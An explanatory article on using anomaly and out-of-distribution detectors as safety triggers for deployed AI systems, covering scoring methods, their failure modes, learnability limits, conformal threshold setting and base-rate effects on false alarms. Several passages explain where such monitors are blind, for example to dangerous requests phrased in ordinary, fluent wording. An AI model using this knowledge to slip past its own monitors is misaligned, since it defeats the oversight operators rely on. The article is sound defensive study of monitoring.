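# Novelty as a danger signal: when anomaly detection can trigger safety measures in AI systems

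## What anomaly monitoring is and what it assumes

Anomaly detection is the search for cases that do not fit an established pattern. Banks use it on card payments, security teams on network traffic, and engineers on machine sensor readings. AI developers use it on their models' inputs and outputs. An anomaly monitor, also called a novelty detector, is a program that scores how far each case departs from a record of normal cases and raises an alarm when the score passes a set level. An operator can use that alarm as a safety trigger to interrupt the AI system's normal operation, but this makes sense only if unfamiliar cases are dangerous often enough to justify the interruption.

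A furniture retailer, for example, might run its customer-service assistant on a language model. The retailer's engineers collect 50,000 past conversations that staff have read and found harmless. These form the reference set, from which the monitor learns what is normal. The monitor turns each conversation into a list of numbers and scores a new conversation by how far its list is from the nearest lists in the reference set. The engineers pick a threshold, and any conversation that scores above it sets off an alarm. The assistant then switches from its normal response to a fallback, which could be to stop, refuse, ask a question or hand the customer to a member of staff.

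Machine learning researchers call a case in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the reference set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. The monitor has only a conversation's score, which can be a misleading guide to its source. A regular customer's ordinary complaint may score high because it is oddly phrased, and a fraudster's message may score low because it reads like a regular customer's.

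Suppose that in one month the assistant handles 20,000 harmless conversations and 20 dangerous ones, in which somebody tries to talk it into revealing other customers' addresses. The monitor flags 15 of the 20, so its recall is 75%. It also flags 200 of the 20,000 harmless conversations, a false alarm rate of 1% (most papers call this the false positive rate). Staff receive 215 alarms, of which 15 point to real danger, and the precision is about 7%. In symbols, with s(x) for the score of a conversation x and t for the threshold:

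- recall = P(s(x) > t, given that x is dangerous)
- false alarm rate = P(s(x) > t, given that x is harmless)
- precision = P(x is dangerous, given that s(x) > t)

Lowering the threshold can raise recall and the false alarm rate but never reduce them. Precision is the share of alarms that coincide with real danger, and it depends on how rare danger is as well as on the monitor.

### Known bad patterns and departures from normal

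The retailer could instead have listed what it does not want, an approach that security specialists call misuse detection. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Snort, an open-source program that compares network traffic with a library of malicious patterns. For a Linux web server, one such pattern is a request that contains the location of the system's password file. The counterpart for a language model is a guard model, a classifier that learns to flag unsafe conversations from labelled safe and unsafe examples. Misuse detectors work well on attacks that resemble their examples but poorly on new kinds of attack.

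An anomaly monitor models ordinary use and flags whatever deviates from it. Its appeal is that it needs no examples of attacks, so it has at least a chance of catching one that nobody has seen before. The approach assumes that malicious activity looks different from normal use, a premise that Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, two researchers in network security, trace to Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Denning reasoned that anyone who exploits a computer's weaknesses has to use the computer abnormally. For example, a person guessing passwords produces an unusual number of failed logins. An intruder who has taken over an account is likely to log in at odd hours or from an odd place, and to look through files that the owner seldom opens.

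Denning's setting was a single computer whose users had habits that an operator could record. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor object that later researchers applied the same assumptions "essentially unaltered" to whole networks, and question whether the assumptions hold there.

Denning's premise, that malicious activity will look strange, also has a logical limit that matters more for safety triggers. Treating every alarm as a sign of danger requires the converse as well, that strange activity is malicious, or likely enough to be. The premise supports recall and the converse supports precision, and neither implies the other. Even if every burglar is a stranger to the household, almost no strangers who come to the door are burglars. Rimmer and colleagues list "all attacks are rare and anomalous" and "all anomalies are malicious" as separate assumptions, and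 an anomaly monitor on a network needs both.

### The closed-world assumption

The converse is a version of what Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, called the closed-world assumption, which treats a positive fact as false if the database yields no proof of it. Reiter's example is an airline's database, which lists only the flights that exist. Someone who finds no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103 concludes that the flight does not connect them.

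An example from the same paper shows why such a rule is useful. A school has four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The record holds four facts: a teaches A, a teaches B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Any reader asked who does not teach B would answer c and d. Ordinary logic returns nobody, because the record doesn't state that either of them does not teach B. To get such answers without the closed-world assumption, someone would have to enter all eight negative facts by hand. In a real database the negative facts generally far outnumber the positive ones, so listing them may not be feasible.

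Reiter noted that the assumption requires complete knowledge of the domain. If the school did not know whether a teaches C, the blank in the record would no longer mean "no". Partial knowledge can also produce a contradiction. Suppose a database records that a or b has some property, but not which. The database doesn't prove that a has it or that b has it, so the assumption concludes that neither does, which contradicts the record. Reiter thought that most applications met the condition. That is plausible for airlines, since an airline decides which flights exist and can list them all.

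Ian Witten and colleagues' textbook *Data Mining* also applies the term "closed-world assumption" to machine learning. They describe a learner that receives only positive examples of a concept, such as the pairs of people in a family tree in which one is the other's sister, and treats every other pair as a negative example. They say the assumption has little practical use because real problems rarely come with a guarantee that the examples cover every case.

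The retailer's monitor relies on a weaker version of this assumption, since a conversation passes if it is close enough to one in the reference set. But when a conversation falls past the threshold, an operator who treats the alarm as danger makes the same inference as the airline clerk, without the clerk's justification. The retailer does not decide what its customers will ask, so its fifty thousand harmless conversations are only a sample of acceptable requests, not a complete list.

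The same phrase has two other senses in the technical literature. Rimmer and colleagues apply it to misuse detectors, whose designers assume that training has covered every type of attack; they call an anomaly monitor "open-world" because it can flag attacks that nobody has catalogued. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use it for the developer's assumption that training, testing and run-time data all come from one distribution. Each usage assumes that some body of knowledge is complete. For an operator who treats novelty as danger, that body of knowledge is the list of acceptable cases.

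### Why strangeness is a poor guide to attacks

Sommer and Paxson argued against relying on this assumption in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Paxson had written Bro, a widely used network monitor now called Zeek. Researchers had published many anomaly detectors for network attacks, but operators hardly ever ran them, even though machine learning was doing well at recommending products, reading scanned text and filtering spam. Sommer and Paxson attributed this to finding attacks being a different sort of task.

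Learning programs are good at finding things that resemble their examples. A recommendation engine looks for products similar to those a customer has bought, and a spam filter learns from large numbers of both wanted and unwanted messages. An anomaly monitor has only normal examples and must infer from them where normal ends. Its decisions are reliable only if its model of normal is close to perfect. When Rimmer and colleagues revisited these problems twelve years later, they saw no prospect of such a model for networks. Benign behaviour does not follow one common distribution, and they consider it safest to assume that a model will leave some of it out.

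Errors also have worse consequences in security monitoring than in the success stories. A shopper ignores a bad recommendation, and a spell-checker can repair a letter that a scanner misread. A spam filter can let doubtful mail through, because one more unwanted message does little harm. A security monitor can't favor one kind of error in this way, because a false alarm wastes an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage.

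Network traffic also varies greatly even when nothing is wrong. The volume of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications can all change unpredictably over periods from seconds to hours, so large deviations from the average are common. Averaging over longer periods reduces this variation, but it can also hide a brief attack.

Researchers had trouble even measuring how well their monitors worked. Operators seldom release real traffic because it contains private information, and much of the field relied on public datasets from the late 1990s. Rimmer and colleagues report that many researchers kept using inadequate datasets to compare their results with earlier ones. They add that even modern benchmarks are not claimed to reproduce the true ratio of attacks to harmless traffic, which makes laboratory error rates hard to rely on.

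The remaining difficulty is what Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap, the difference between "abnormal" and "harmful". A monitor detects that a machine's web traffic did not match its usual profile, but the operator wants to know whether somebody is breaking in. The score cannot settle that because it measures distance from the reference set, while harm depends on who is acting, what they are after and what the organisation permits. Peer-to-peer file sharing, for example, may be normal at a university and against the rules at a bank. A better model would measure more exactly how unfamiliar the event was, but somebody would still have to find out what it was.

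Later experience supports this, at least for networks. According to Rimmer and colleagues, specialists now commonly accept that an anomaly flagged on a network is most probably a false alert. Noise, infrastructure changes and shifts in legitimate users' behavior all produce deviations. Commercial products very rarely use anomaly detection alone and usually combine it with misuse detection.

Sommer and Paxson still saw promise in the method, especially when its designers can clearly define the context in which it runs. They advised researchers to keep the scope narrow and to be clear about which attacks they hope to find. Rimmer and colleagues see the field moving that way, with separate detectors for networks of hijacked computers, floods of traffic that overwhelm a service, and intruders who steal data slowly. Engineers of autonomous vehicles define context formally in an operational design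 domain, a statement of the conditions in which a system is to operate.

Some parts of the 2010 argument apply to AI systems more strongly than others. Conversations about sofas probably vary less than the traffic of a large network, and a member of staff can read a flagged conversation in a few minutes, so variety and false alarms may be smaller problems for the retailer than for a network operator. The semantic gap still applies in full, because the score measures only how unusual a question about a sofa is.

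### Four kinds of case

Familiarity and danger are different properties, so the retailer's conversations fall into four groups.

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** (score at or below the threshold) | A customer moves a delivery date. No alarm, correctly. | A fraudster makes a false refund claim in the usual words. No alarm, and the monitor misses the danger. |
| **Novel** (score above the threshold) | A customer asks in Welsh about a product that went on sale yesterday. False alarm. | Somebody hides a request for other customers' addresses in encoded text. Alarm, correctly. |

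There are known cases of familiar behavior that is dangerous and of novel behavior that is harmless. Denning's premise amounts to the claim that the first almost never occurs, and the closed-world assumption amounts to the same claim about the second.

Harmless novelty, or benign novelty, can occur even within the conditions a system was designed for. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic-sign detector for a self-driving car on the European market. The detector may not learn a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images, even though the sign is legitimate and found on the roads the car was built for.

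Dangerous activity can look normal to a monitor for several reasons. The reference set may already contain attacks. Rimmer and colleagues note that traffic from a live network is never free of attacks unless somebody cleans it, and a monitor that learns from uncleaned traffic learns the attacks as normal. Some hostile activity, such as scanning a network for ways in, has become so common that it makes up a large part of the background traffic. Other attacks consist of events that are ordinary on their own. One mistyped password is unremarkable and only a long run of them reveals that someone is guessing, so a monitor that scores each login separately will pass every one. Attackers can also imitate normal traffic on purpose. The review by Rimmer and colleagues cites an analysis by Iglesias and colleagues, who measured how far attacks lie from other traffic. Attacks lay further out on average,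 as Denning's premise predicts, but the distributions of attacks and other traffic overlapped strongly.

Anyone who uses novelty as a danger signal therefore has to ask how much novel traffic is harmless and how much dangerous traffic is familiar. The first depends partly on the novelty rate, the share of harmless traffic that is unfamiliar to the monitor. If the monitor flags everything unfamiliar, the novelty rate is its false alarm rate, which was 1% in the retailer's month. The monitor misses the dangerous traffic that is familiar, which was 25% of all dangerous traffic in the same month.

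## How a detector scores unfamiliarity

Engineers can choose among several formulas for a monitor's score. Some reuse the output of a classifier built for another job, some use the probability that a generative model assigns to the case, and others measure distance from the reference set. Each formula defines "unfamiliar" differently, so two formulas can rank the same pair of conversations in opposite orders.

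Researchers usually compare scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC does not depend on an alarm threshold or on how rare unfamiliar cases are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.

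### Classifier confidence

Suppose the retailer already has a classifier that sorts messages into deliveries, returns and product questions. For each message it computes one raw number per class, z, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the monitor uses the largest of them:

- p(class c) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j), summing over all classes j
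- unfamiliarity = 1 − the largest p(class c)

A message with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 scores 0.02, and one with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 scores 0.60. The score takes almost no extra computation, since the classifier computes the probabilities anyway.

Softmax probabilities have to add up to 1 even when a message belongs to none of the classes. Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits. In a two-class problem, logits of 5 and 0 give a top probability of 0.993, and so do logits of 10 and 5. A variant called the energy score, −log Σ exp(z_j), keeps that information. It is about −5 for the first pair and −10 for the second, and lower energy counts as more familiar.

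Keeping the information does not always help. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a classifier to sort photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class, with 93% accuracy. Shah then tested whether the classifier's confidence could separate leaves from other things. The AUROC was 0.482 for cars and 0.415 for flowers, both worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The energy score had AUROCs of 0.516 for cars and 0.404 for flowers.

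Confidence measures how strongly a classifier favors one known class over the others, not whether the input belongs to any of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives examples of high confidence on unfamiliar inputs and low confidence on familiar ones. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks. Image classifiers had low confidence on familiar photographs that contained several objects, because more than one label was correct.

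They also tested 14 image models on three sets of unfamiliar pictures. At a threshold that let through 95% of familiar images, softmax confidence let through an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones. (Researchers call this figure the false positive rate at 95%, although it counts misses, not false alarms.) The results were worse for text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on familiar material, but about 95% of sentences from image captions also passed as familiar.

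### Likelihood and perplexity

A generative model estimates how probable each possible input is, so an engineer can train one on the reference set and treat improbable inputs as unfamiliar. The score is −log p(x), often called surprise. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The monitor averages the surprise over all n tokens:

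- mean surprise = −(1/n) Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)
- perplexity = exp(mean surprise)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token at 2 nats had a probability of about 14%, and one at 8 nats had a probability of about 0.03%.

Averaging stops long conversations from scoring high merely because they are long, but it also dilutes the effect of short unusual passages. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens, of which 195 are ordinary, at 2 nats each, and 5 belong to a dangerous request, at 8 nats each. The mean is (390 + 40) / 200 = 2.15 nats per token, compared with 2 without the request, so perplexity rises only from 7.4 to 8.6. Messages from a harmless customer with a slightly odd style, at 2.2 nats per token, score higher than this conversation, so any threshold that catches the dangerous request also flags the harmless customer.

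The engineers could instead score every run of five consecutive tokens and keep the highest score. If the five surprising tokens are consecutive, their run scores 8. But a conversation of 200 tokens contains 196 such runs, and a rare surname or a mistyped order number may give one of them the same score. Neither version helps with a dangerous request in plain, fluent English, because its tokens may all score low.

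### Mahalanobis distance

Distance scores work on the list of numbers that represents each case. These numbers are the case's features, and engineers commonly take them from the next-to-last layer of a neural network. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the average of the reference set, in units of how much the reference set varies in each direction:

- D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

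Here μ is the average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the reference set has labelled classes, the monitor computes the distance to each class's average and keeps the smallest. Some papers leave out the square root, which does not change the ranking.

For two uncorrelated features with an average of (0, 0) and variances of 1 and 0.01, the formula reduces to √(x₁²/1 + x₂²/0.01).

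| Point | Ordinary distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | √(4/1) = 2 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | √(0.25/0.01) = 5 |

The point four times nearer by ordinary distance scores two and a half times as high, because the score depends on how much the reference set varies in each direction. If the retailer's first feature tracks message length and the second tracks language, a short question in Welsh scores high because nearly every past customer wrote in English. A very long message with hidden instructions may score low because past messages came in all lengths. The reference set contains no information about which of these directions are related to danger.

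Li and colleagues measured how much this weakens detection. In four image classifiers, they restricted the Mahalanobis score to the feature directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images, which raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, directions that suited one set made detection worse on others, and finding them required examples of the unfamiliar images, which an anomaly monitor doesn't have. In another test, they gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike. With each step, the covariance described the familiar images less accurately, but the score detected unfamiliar ones better.

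### Nearest-neighbour distance

Mahalanobis distance suits a reference set that forms one oval cloud. If the retailer's conversations form two separate clouds, say deliveries and returns, and the monitor treats them as one, the average may fall in the empty space between them. A conversation unlike any in the reference set could then score zero. Nearest-neighbour distance, the score in the retailer's original monitor, avoids this because it uses no average:

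- s(x) = distance from x to the k-th closest member of the reference set

The engineers choose k. With k = 1, a single attack that slipped into the reference set makes every close copy of it look familiar. With k = 10, the set must contain ten similar attacks for that to happen.

This score works poorly when some kinds of harmless case are much rarer than others. Suppose that delivery questions lie about 0.1 apart, because the reference set has thousands of them, while the few questions about restoring antique chairs lie about 1 apart. An ordinary new question about an antique chair then scores about 1, while a bizarre message 0.5 from the nearest delivery question scores only 0.5. A threshold low enough to catch the bizarre message will also flag most questions about antique chairs.

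Distance also cannot reveal a danger that lies among familiar cases. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, recommend distance methods for anomalies at the extreme edges of normal data and propose a different method for rare anomalies inside it. Their program, SPARKER, compares a batch of cases with a reference set and looks for regions where the batch has more or fewer cases than expected. A retailer using such a method might notice forty similar questions about addresses in one hour, even if each question looked ordinary. The test needs a batch large enough to show an excess, so the retailer could not use it to stop the first question.

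### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models that an engineer trains on the same task, usually from different random starting points. The training data push all of them towards the same answers on familiar cases, but on unfamiliar ones they may differ. The usual measure of their disagreement relies on entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero for a certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely:

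- disagreement = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

If two models both give a message a 50% chance of being about a return and a 50% chance of being about a delivery, their disagreement is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. If one model is certain the message is about a return and the other is certain it is about a delivery, the average prediction is still 50/50, but the disagreement is 0.69 − 0 = 0.69. The measure can therefore distinguish an ambiguous message from one for which the training data did not settle the answer, which confidence alone cannot do.

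The models still disagree only about which known class to choose, though, and they may all make the same confident mistake. Li and colleagues argue that more training data can make the score worse, because with unlimited familiar data the models would converge and stop disagreeing, even on unfamiliar inputs. In their experiment, a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as its training set grew.

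That argument relies on the assumption that enough data leaves only one set of model parameters that fits. This is reasonable for the experiment, which applied the method only to the final layer. But large networks can fit the same data in many ways, so the predictions of a full ensemble may keep differing on unfamiliar inputs for much longer.

### When unfamiliar images look more likely than familiar ones

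Likelihood once seemed the most principled of these scores, because it comes directly from a model of the reference set and needs no classes. Christopher Bishop proposed it in 1994 to decide when a neural network should not make a prediction. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on the generative models of the time and found that it could fail completely.

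"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" describes a test of a model called Glow, which was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then shown photographs of house numbers. Surprise was measured in bits per dimension, where a dimension is one colour value of one pixel and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits and the house numbers averaged 2.389, so the model gave the unfamiliar images a much higher likelihood. A monitor that flags low likelihood would have passed the house numbers and flagged the CIFAR-10 photographs first. Two other types of generative model behaved in the same way, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models changed almost nothing. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood.

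Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result to the house-number images having roughly the same average colour values as CIFAR-10 but varying less around them. If familiar values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, most of them lie some way from the peak. Unfamiliar values with the same average and a standard deviation of 0.1 lie almost entirely at the peak, so their average likelihood is higher. Greying an image, which moves its pixels towards the average, also raised its likelihood, as expected from this explanation.

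Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed a fix in a follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). The most likely outcome can almost never happen. If a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. Nearly all real sequences have about 900 heads. Similarly, a bell curve in d dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 is highest at its centre, but nearly all samples from it lie about √d from the centre. For an image with 3,072 colour values, that distance is about 55.

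Their test therefore flags inputs whose surprise is unusually low as well as those whose surprise is unusually high. For a batch of M inputs, it sounds an alarm if

- |average surprise of the batch − average surprise of the training set| > ε

The tolerance ε was set using many batches drawn from familiar images held out of training. With the model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and 100% of batches of ten, but only 1% of familiar batches.

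The repair works best on batches from a single source, which limits its use in a safety trigger because a dangerous message usually arrives alone among harmless ones. It also fails when the model assigns familiar and unfamiliar inputs similar likelihoods on average. For example, a Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave faces and CIFAR-10 photographs such similar likelihoods that no tolerance could separate them.

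Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection that "typical" depends on what the engineer chooses to measure. The centre of a bell curve in many dimensions is very untypical if the engineer measures distance from the centre, but typical if the engineer measures the average of the coordinates. They see a similar problem with likelihood. Suppose a collection of animal pictures covers 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with as many dogs as cats. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will treat any dog as about 100 times less likely than any cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect pictures of furniture. The engineer needs the probability that an input came from some other source, and a model of the familiar data alone cannot supply this because it depends on what the other source produces.

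Better generative models have not removed the problem. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer, a newer kind of image generator, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its score detected pictures of plants and animals from another collection reasonably well but failed badly on pictures of textures. The model could often reconstruct the textures accurately from noisy copies, although it had never trained on them.

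### Features that leave out what matters

Distance scores depend on the network's features, and a network is unlikely to learn features that its training task does not reward. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The training task did not require separating dogs from cats, so the dogs' features fell almost entirely among the cats'. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, and no threshold could have reliably separated the dogs from the training classes.

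The retailer could have the same problem. If its detector uses features from a model that learned to sort messages by topic, a polite attempt to get another customer's address may have nearly the same features as a polite request to correct one's own.

To estimate how much of the error comes from the features, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no anomaly monitor has. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than 5% short of a perfect AUROC on the hardest comparison. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong because the classifier could draw only flat boundaries and a more flexible one might have done better. The gap between the classifier and ordinary detection scores was larger, though, and a monitor without unfamiliar examples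 has no obvious way to close it.

An engineer can try to supply such examples by adding an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". The network then identified bottles and cans as outsiders but failed to do so for hamsters and mice. Another method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unrelated images. It improved detection in most of their tests, but accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, such as blurred or noisy ones. This is a serious drawback for a safety trigger, because a blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat, and an operator would usually want the system to cope with it rather than raise an alarm.

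Shah's experiment with apple leaves is more encouraging. Shah added 1,600 varied images as examples of "anything else" and tested on cars, textures and flowers, none of which appeared in those images. AUROC reached at least 0.999 on all three. Fine-tuning the energy score with the same images raised its AUROC on flowers from 0.404 to 0.952, while accuracy on leaves fell by about one percentage point. These results are compatible with the earlier ones because close-up photographs of apple leaves resemble one another and little else, and 1,600 varied images cover a much wider range than cups and skyscrapers do. The argument that these scores measure the wrong thing implies only that an engineer cannot tell from familiar data alone when they will fail.

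### When detection is learnable at all

These failures might reflect poor methods, which somebody could improve, or a limit on any method. In 2022 Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, addressed this with the tools of learning theory. In the simplest version of their set-up, a detector has to label each case familiar or unfamiliar, and its risk is

- R = (1 − π) × (error rate on familiar cases) + π × (error rate on unfamiliar cases)

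where π is the share of unfamiliar cases in use. The learner sees n familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable for a family of situations if one learning method brings the expected risk as close as desired to the best achievable risk as n grows, in every situation in the family.

Fang and colleagues proved that if the family includes every possible situation, no method whose rules can tell at least some cases apart can learn detection. The main obstacle is overlap. Suppose a certain wording occurs in both familiar and unfamiliar messages. The best rule passes that wording if unfamiliar messages are rare and flags it if they are common. The learner has seen only familiar messages, so it cannot work out which rule to adopt, however many it collects.

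Ruling out overlap is not enough, because Fang and colleagues also proved an impossibility result for situations in which no case can be both familiar and unfamiliar. The result assumes that the detector's rules have limited capacity to fit arbitrary patterns (a finite VC dimension), that for any given case some rule can flag it, and that some rule accepts infinitely many cases. Many practical detectors satisfy all three assumptions. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to AUROC and found similar limits, so ranking cases without a threshold does not avoid them.

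Fang and colleagues also proved that, for detectors built from fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite, provided familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap. Digital images are finite in number, but there are 256 to the power of 3,072 possible images of CIFAR-10's size, and no reference set will cover a meaningful fraction of them. If the inputs are bounded and there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when one rule can come close to the lowest possible error on both the familiar data and every unfamiliar source that might accompany it. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

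*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar cases does not guarantee that detection is learnable, even with no limit on the detector's capacity and as many examples as each situation requires. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The paper also contains the most useful positive result for an anomaly monitor. Detection does become learnable if every unfamiliar case lies more than some known distance τ from every familiar one.

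The method behind that proof accepts a case only if the examples show that it cannot be unfamiliar. With a guaranteed gap, the monitor can accept every case within τ of some member of the reference set, which is the same as using the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. This monitor never misses an unfamiliar case, so all its errors are false alarms, and these become rarer as the reference set grows. If the familiar region also has a known maximum size, the engineer can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough, though that number can grow exponentially with the number of features.

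The retailer has no such guarantee, since a fraudster who copies the wording of real customers closes the gap.

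## How rare danger and common novelty produce false alarms

Whichever score the retailer uses, someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. Engineers often choose it by intuition or by looking at a plot of the scores. Conformal calibration is a more principled method that limits the false alarm rate, provided that new harmless conversations come from the same source as the reference set. Even when the method works as intended, most alarms will be false if danger is rare enough. Harmless conversations from outside the reference source can cause many more false alarms.

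### Setting a threshold from reference scores

The engineers first divide the 50,000 reference conversations. The monitor learns from 40,001 of them, and the engineers set aside the other 9,999 and score them as if they were new. They cannot reuse the conversations that the monitor has stored, because each of those lies at distance zero from itself. The monitor then converts the score s(x) of every incoming conversation into a conformal p-value, which Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, define as

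- p(x) = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1)

The reference scores here are those of the n conversations set aside. If 49 of the 9,999 score at least as high as a new conversation, its p-value is 50/10,000, or 0.5%. The operator chooses a tolerable false alarm rate, α, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever p ≤ α. With α at 1%, it flags any conversation that scores above the hundredth-highest reference score.

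Under the guarantee, a harmless conversation from the reference source has a probability of at most α of setting off an alarm. If such a conversation is ranked by score with the 9,999 reference conversations, it is equally likely to land in any of the 10,000 places. Only the top 100 places set off an alarm, so the probability is 1%, and ties can only lower it. This holds even for a bad score, because the argument doesn't depend on how the score works. However, a bad score still lowers recall, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

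A small reference set limits how low the operator can usefully set α. The p-value cannot fall below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of reference conversations. With 99 conversations it is never less than 1%, so a monitor with α at 0.5% would never raise an alarm.

The guarantee is also an average over all the reference sets the retailer might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that this may not satisfy somebody who has only one. With 999 conversations set aside and α at 1%, about one retailer in ten would have a true false alarm rate above 1.4%. With 9,999 conversations, about one in ten would have a rate above 1.1%. The paper offers stricter p-values whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of users, such as 90%, but they lower recall somewhat.

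*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on three language models that score emails for phishing rather than novelty, but the calibration is the same. With a target of 1%, the conformal thresholds produced false alarm rates of 0.6%, 0.8% and 0.1%, compared with 0.8%, 4.0% and 1.5% for thresholds tuned in the usual way on a validation set. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the lower false alarm rate came with a drop in recall from 89% to 56%. GPT-4o had returned only ten different scores, so many emails shared the same score and any change in the threshold affected all of them together.

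### The closed-world assumption in statistical form

The ranking argument requires the new harmless conversation to be exchangeable with the reference conversations, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. If someone shuffled the new one in among the old ones, the scores would not help a reader find it. Conversations drawn independently from one unchanging source are exchangeable. *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?* (2023) uses "closed-world assumption" in this sense, as Hodge and colleagues do.

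This requires less than Reiter's version, which needed a complete list of the facts. The reference set can lack some acceptable cases, as long as its source produces every kind of acceptable case as often as it will occur in use. A harmless request that appears once in 100,000 conversations may well be missing from the set and cause an alarm, but the rate α already accounts for such alarms. The rate does not cover alarms caused by questions about a product that did not exist when the retailer collected the conversations.

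The way people collect reference cases can break exchangeability before the monitor starts. Bista and colleagues note that confirmed-legitimate examples come from automatic clearance, analysts' reviews or customers' confirmations, and that each route favors some cases over others. If the retailer's staff left out conversations they found hard to judge, odd but harmless ones will be under-represented, and the threshold will be too low for incoming traffic.

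The damage this can do is limited. The total variation distance between two sources is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If the harmless traffic lies at a distance ε from the reference source, Bista and colleagues state that a monitor set to a false alarm rate of α will have an actual rate of at most α + ε. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved bounds of this kind for conformal prediction in general. When 5% of harmless traffic comes from somewhere new and the rest is unchanged, ε is at most 5%, so a monitor set to 1% could have a false alarm rate of up to 6%. This is reassuring only if a 6% rate is tolerable. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also calls the distance impractical to estimate without knowing the two distributions' densities.

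An operator can test the exchangeability assumption on fresh conversations that staff have confirmed to be harmless. If it holds, the p-values for these conversations should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about 5% below 0.05. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) applies this check to particle-collision data. When background and reference events came from the same region of the data, 4.5% of p-values fell below 0.05, but the p-values were visibly uneven when the reference events came from a neighbouring region.

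Some monitors avoid the problem by continually adjusting the threshold to keep the share of cases flagged at α. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that such a monitor also adapts to slow faults, because it handles them the same way as harmless drift.

### The arithmetic of rare danger

Suppose that the guarantee holds. The operator still wants to know the precision, which also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are dangerous. Write d for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false alarm rate. Out of N cases, N × d are dangerous and the monitor flags N × d × r of them. The other N × (1 − d) are harmless and it flags N × (1 − d) × f of those. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms cancels N:

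- precision = d × r / (d × r + (1 − d) × f)

When danger is rare, 1 − d is close to 1, so the false alarm rate f must be about as low as d × r for half the alarms to be real. If one case in 10,000 is dangerous and recall is 50%, f must be about 0.005%, or one false alarm per 20,000 safe cases.

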